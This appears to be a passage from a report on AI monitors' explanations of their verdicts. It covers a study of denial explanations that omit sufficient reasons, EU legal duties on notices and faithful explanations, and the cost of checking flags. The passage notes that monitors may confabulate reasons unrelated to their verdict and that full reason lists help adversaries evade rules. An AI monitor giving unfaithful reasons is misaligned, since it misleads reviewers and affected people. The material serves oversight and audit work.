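A denial notice can give a true reason and still not tell the person everything they need to change to be approved. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied language models that explained why a rule-based system had denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a denial. The model mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again.

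Let each *R* be a minimal set of facts sufficient for a denial, leaving aside facts that define the request itself. Changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if those facts include at least one from every *R*. The housing case has two such sets, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation covered only one.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. When a denial had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and true reason would have left the person denied even after acting on them. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their ratings barely distinguished helpful explanations from unhelpful ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated a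 helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97% of the time, while a weaker judge did so 67% of the time.

Giving the model a complete list of the reasons for a denial, computed from the rules, helped most. The three small open models that received such a list gave helpful explanations 95% of the time on average. Asking models to name every rule behind the denial themselves also raised the share of helpful explanations, by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with clear room to improve. The five leading commercial models already gave helpful explanations in 92% to 99% of cases, but their average fell to 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. These figures are optimistic because an explanation counted as helpful if any change to the facts it cited would work, even one it didn't suggest.

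A program could compute the full list of reasons in these tests because the rules were exact. A language model applying a written policy doesn't provide such a list, but the operator can approximate one by having the monitor judge each rule separately and including every confirmed violation in the notice. This weakens security because, as Arunkumar V notes, an adversary can learn more about how to get past the rules from a full list of reasons. A company might reasonably give a customer all the reasons and a suspected attacker fewer.

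### What EU law requires

Three provisions of EU law are relevant to these notices and reviews. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store information for their users. Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act cover systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

| Provision | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | 17 February 2024 | A statement of reasons for users whose content or account the service restricts |
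| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I | A design that lets people oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper; probably 2 December 2027 in practice | An explanation for people affected by certain decisions |

*Article 17* requires the service to disclose any use of automated means, name the law or contract term it relied on, explain why the content breaches it, give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, and say how the user can seek redress. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Outsiders can use the database to count the grounds that platforms give, but they would also need the content to check whether a reason was true.

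The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Recording how often reviewers uphold false alarms would help a company show that its oversight works, though the article doesn't require this.

Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Its starting date is less clear than Article 14's. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 86, which therefore applies from the general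 date of 2 August 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach follows the later date.

Many monitors will fall outside these two articles. A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands would rarely count as high-risk. One that an employer uses to watch its staff could, because Annex III covers the monitoring of workers' behavior. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

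#### Does the law require a faithful reason?

None of the three provisions requires a company to test whether a monitor's explanation is faithful. Article 17 comes closest, because the stated ground must be the one the service "relied on", but that duty falls on the company, not the monitor. If a reviewer judges the case independently and finds an unapproved deletion, the company can truthfully give that as its ground, even if a file name caused the original flag. If the monitor acts alone and the company forwards a confabulated explanation, the notice may give a ground that did not affect the decision.

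The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, goes further for fully automated decisions about people. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the EU's highest court (the CJEU), describes a mobile operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It added that an appropriate explanation might include how far different data would have changed the result. An auditor makes the same comparison by renaming a file and running the monitor again.

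According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling also covers cases where the result a company reports differs from the result of its actual profiling. The company must then explain the procedure that produced the actual result. A plausible explanation of the reported result would not be enough, so this rule is the closest of these to a duty of faithfulness.

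In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations, argues that the same standard should govern Article 86. The two laws are worded similarly, but BEUC is also asking for official guidelines, so the point isn't settled. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the right to an explanation, and BEUC accepts that the GDPR takes precedence when it covers a decision.

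A company can describe its procedure without relying on the monitor's explanations of its verdicts. It can state what input the monitor received, which policy it applied, what score led to the flag, and whether a person made the final decision. It can also report the results of its edit tests, including any detail that changed verdicts when it shouldn't have. These statements can be accurate even when nobody knows exactly what caused the verdict in a particular case.

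### What separate checks cost

Most of the extra computing is for the 2,440 flags, not the 100,000 actions. If each flag needs one call for the explanation and two for claims that a program can't check, that adds 7,320 calls a day. This is equal to about 7% of the calls the monitor already makes, though the added calls may be longer. A test of 200 records in three versions takes 600 runs and needs repeating only when the monitor or its instructions change.

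If a person rather than a model checked the same two claims for every flag, at a minute each, the checks would add 81 hours a day to the 203 hours of review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time a false reason wastes. If each of the 180 false main reasons led to an hour of misdirected work, the checks would save as much time as they took by preventing just under half of them. If a false reason wastes only a few minutes, the operator should let a model check the claims and have people check a sample.

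Some monitors only need to give a verdict. An operator who just wants to know how common violations are needs accurate counts but not explanations. A monitor that holds a deletion and asks the user to confirm it doesn't need to explain why, because the user can read the command and knows whether they wanted it. A fixed rule, such as a program that blocks every command to delete a production database, needs no separate explanation because the condition that triggered it is the reason.

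Explanations often lead reviewers to accept wrong verdicts, which is an argument for dropping them more widely. Hiding them from reviewers keeps most of the benefit of dropping them, and the auditor can still use them to find commands the monitor misread and pass verdicts whose explanations describe a violation. But an operator needs more than the verdict when the stated reason decides which team responds, or when someone has to defend themselves against the flag.
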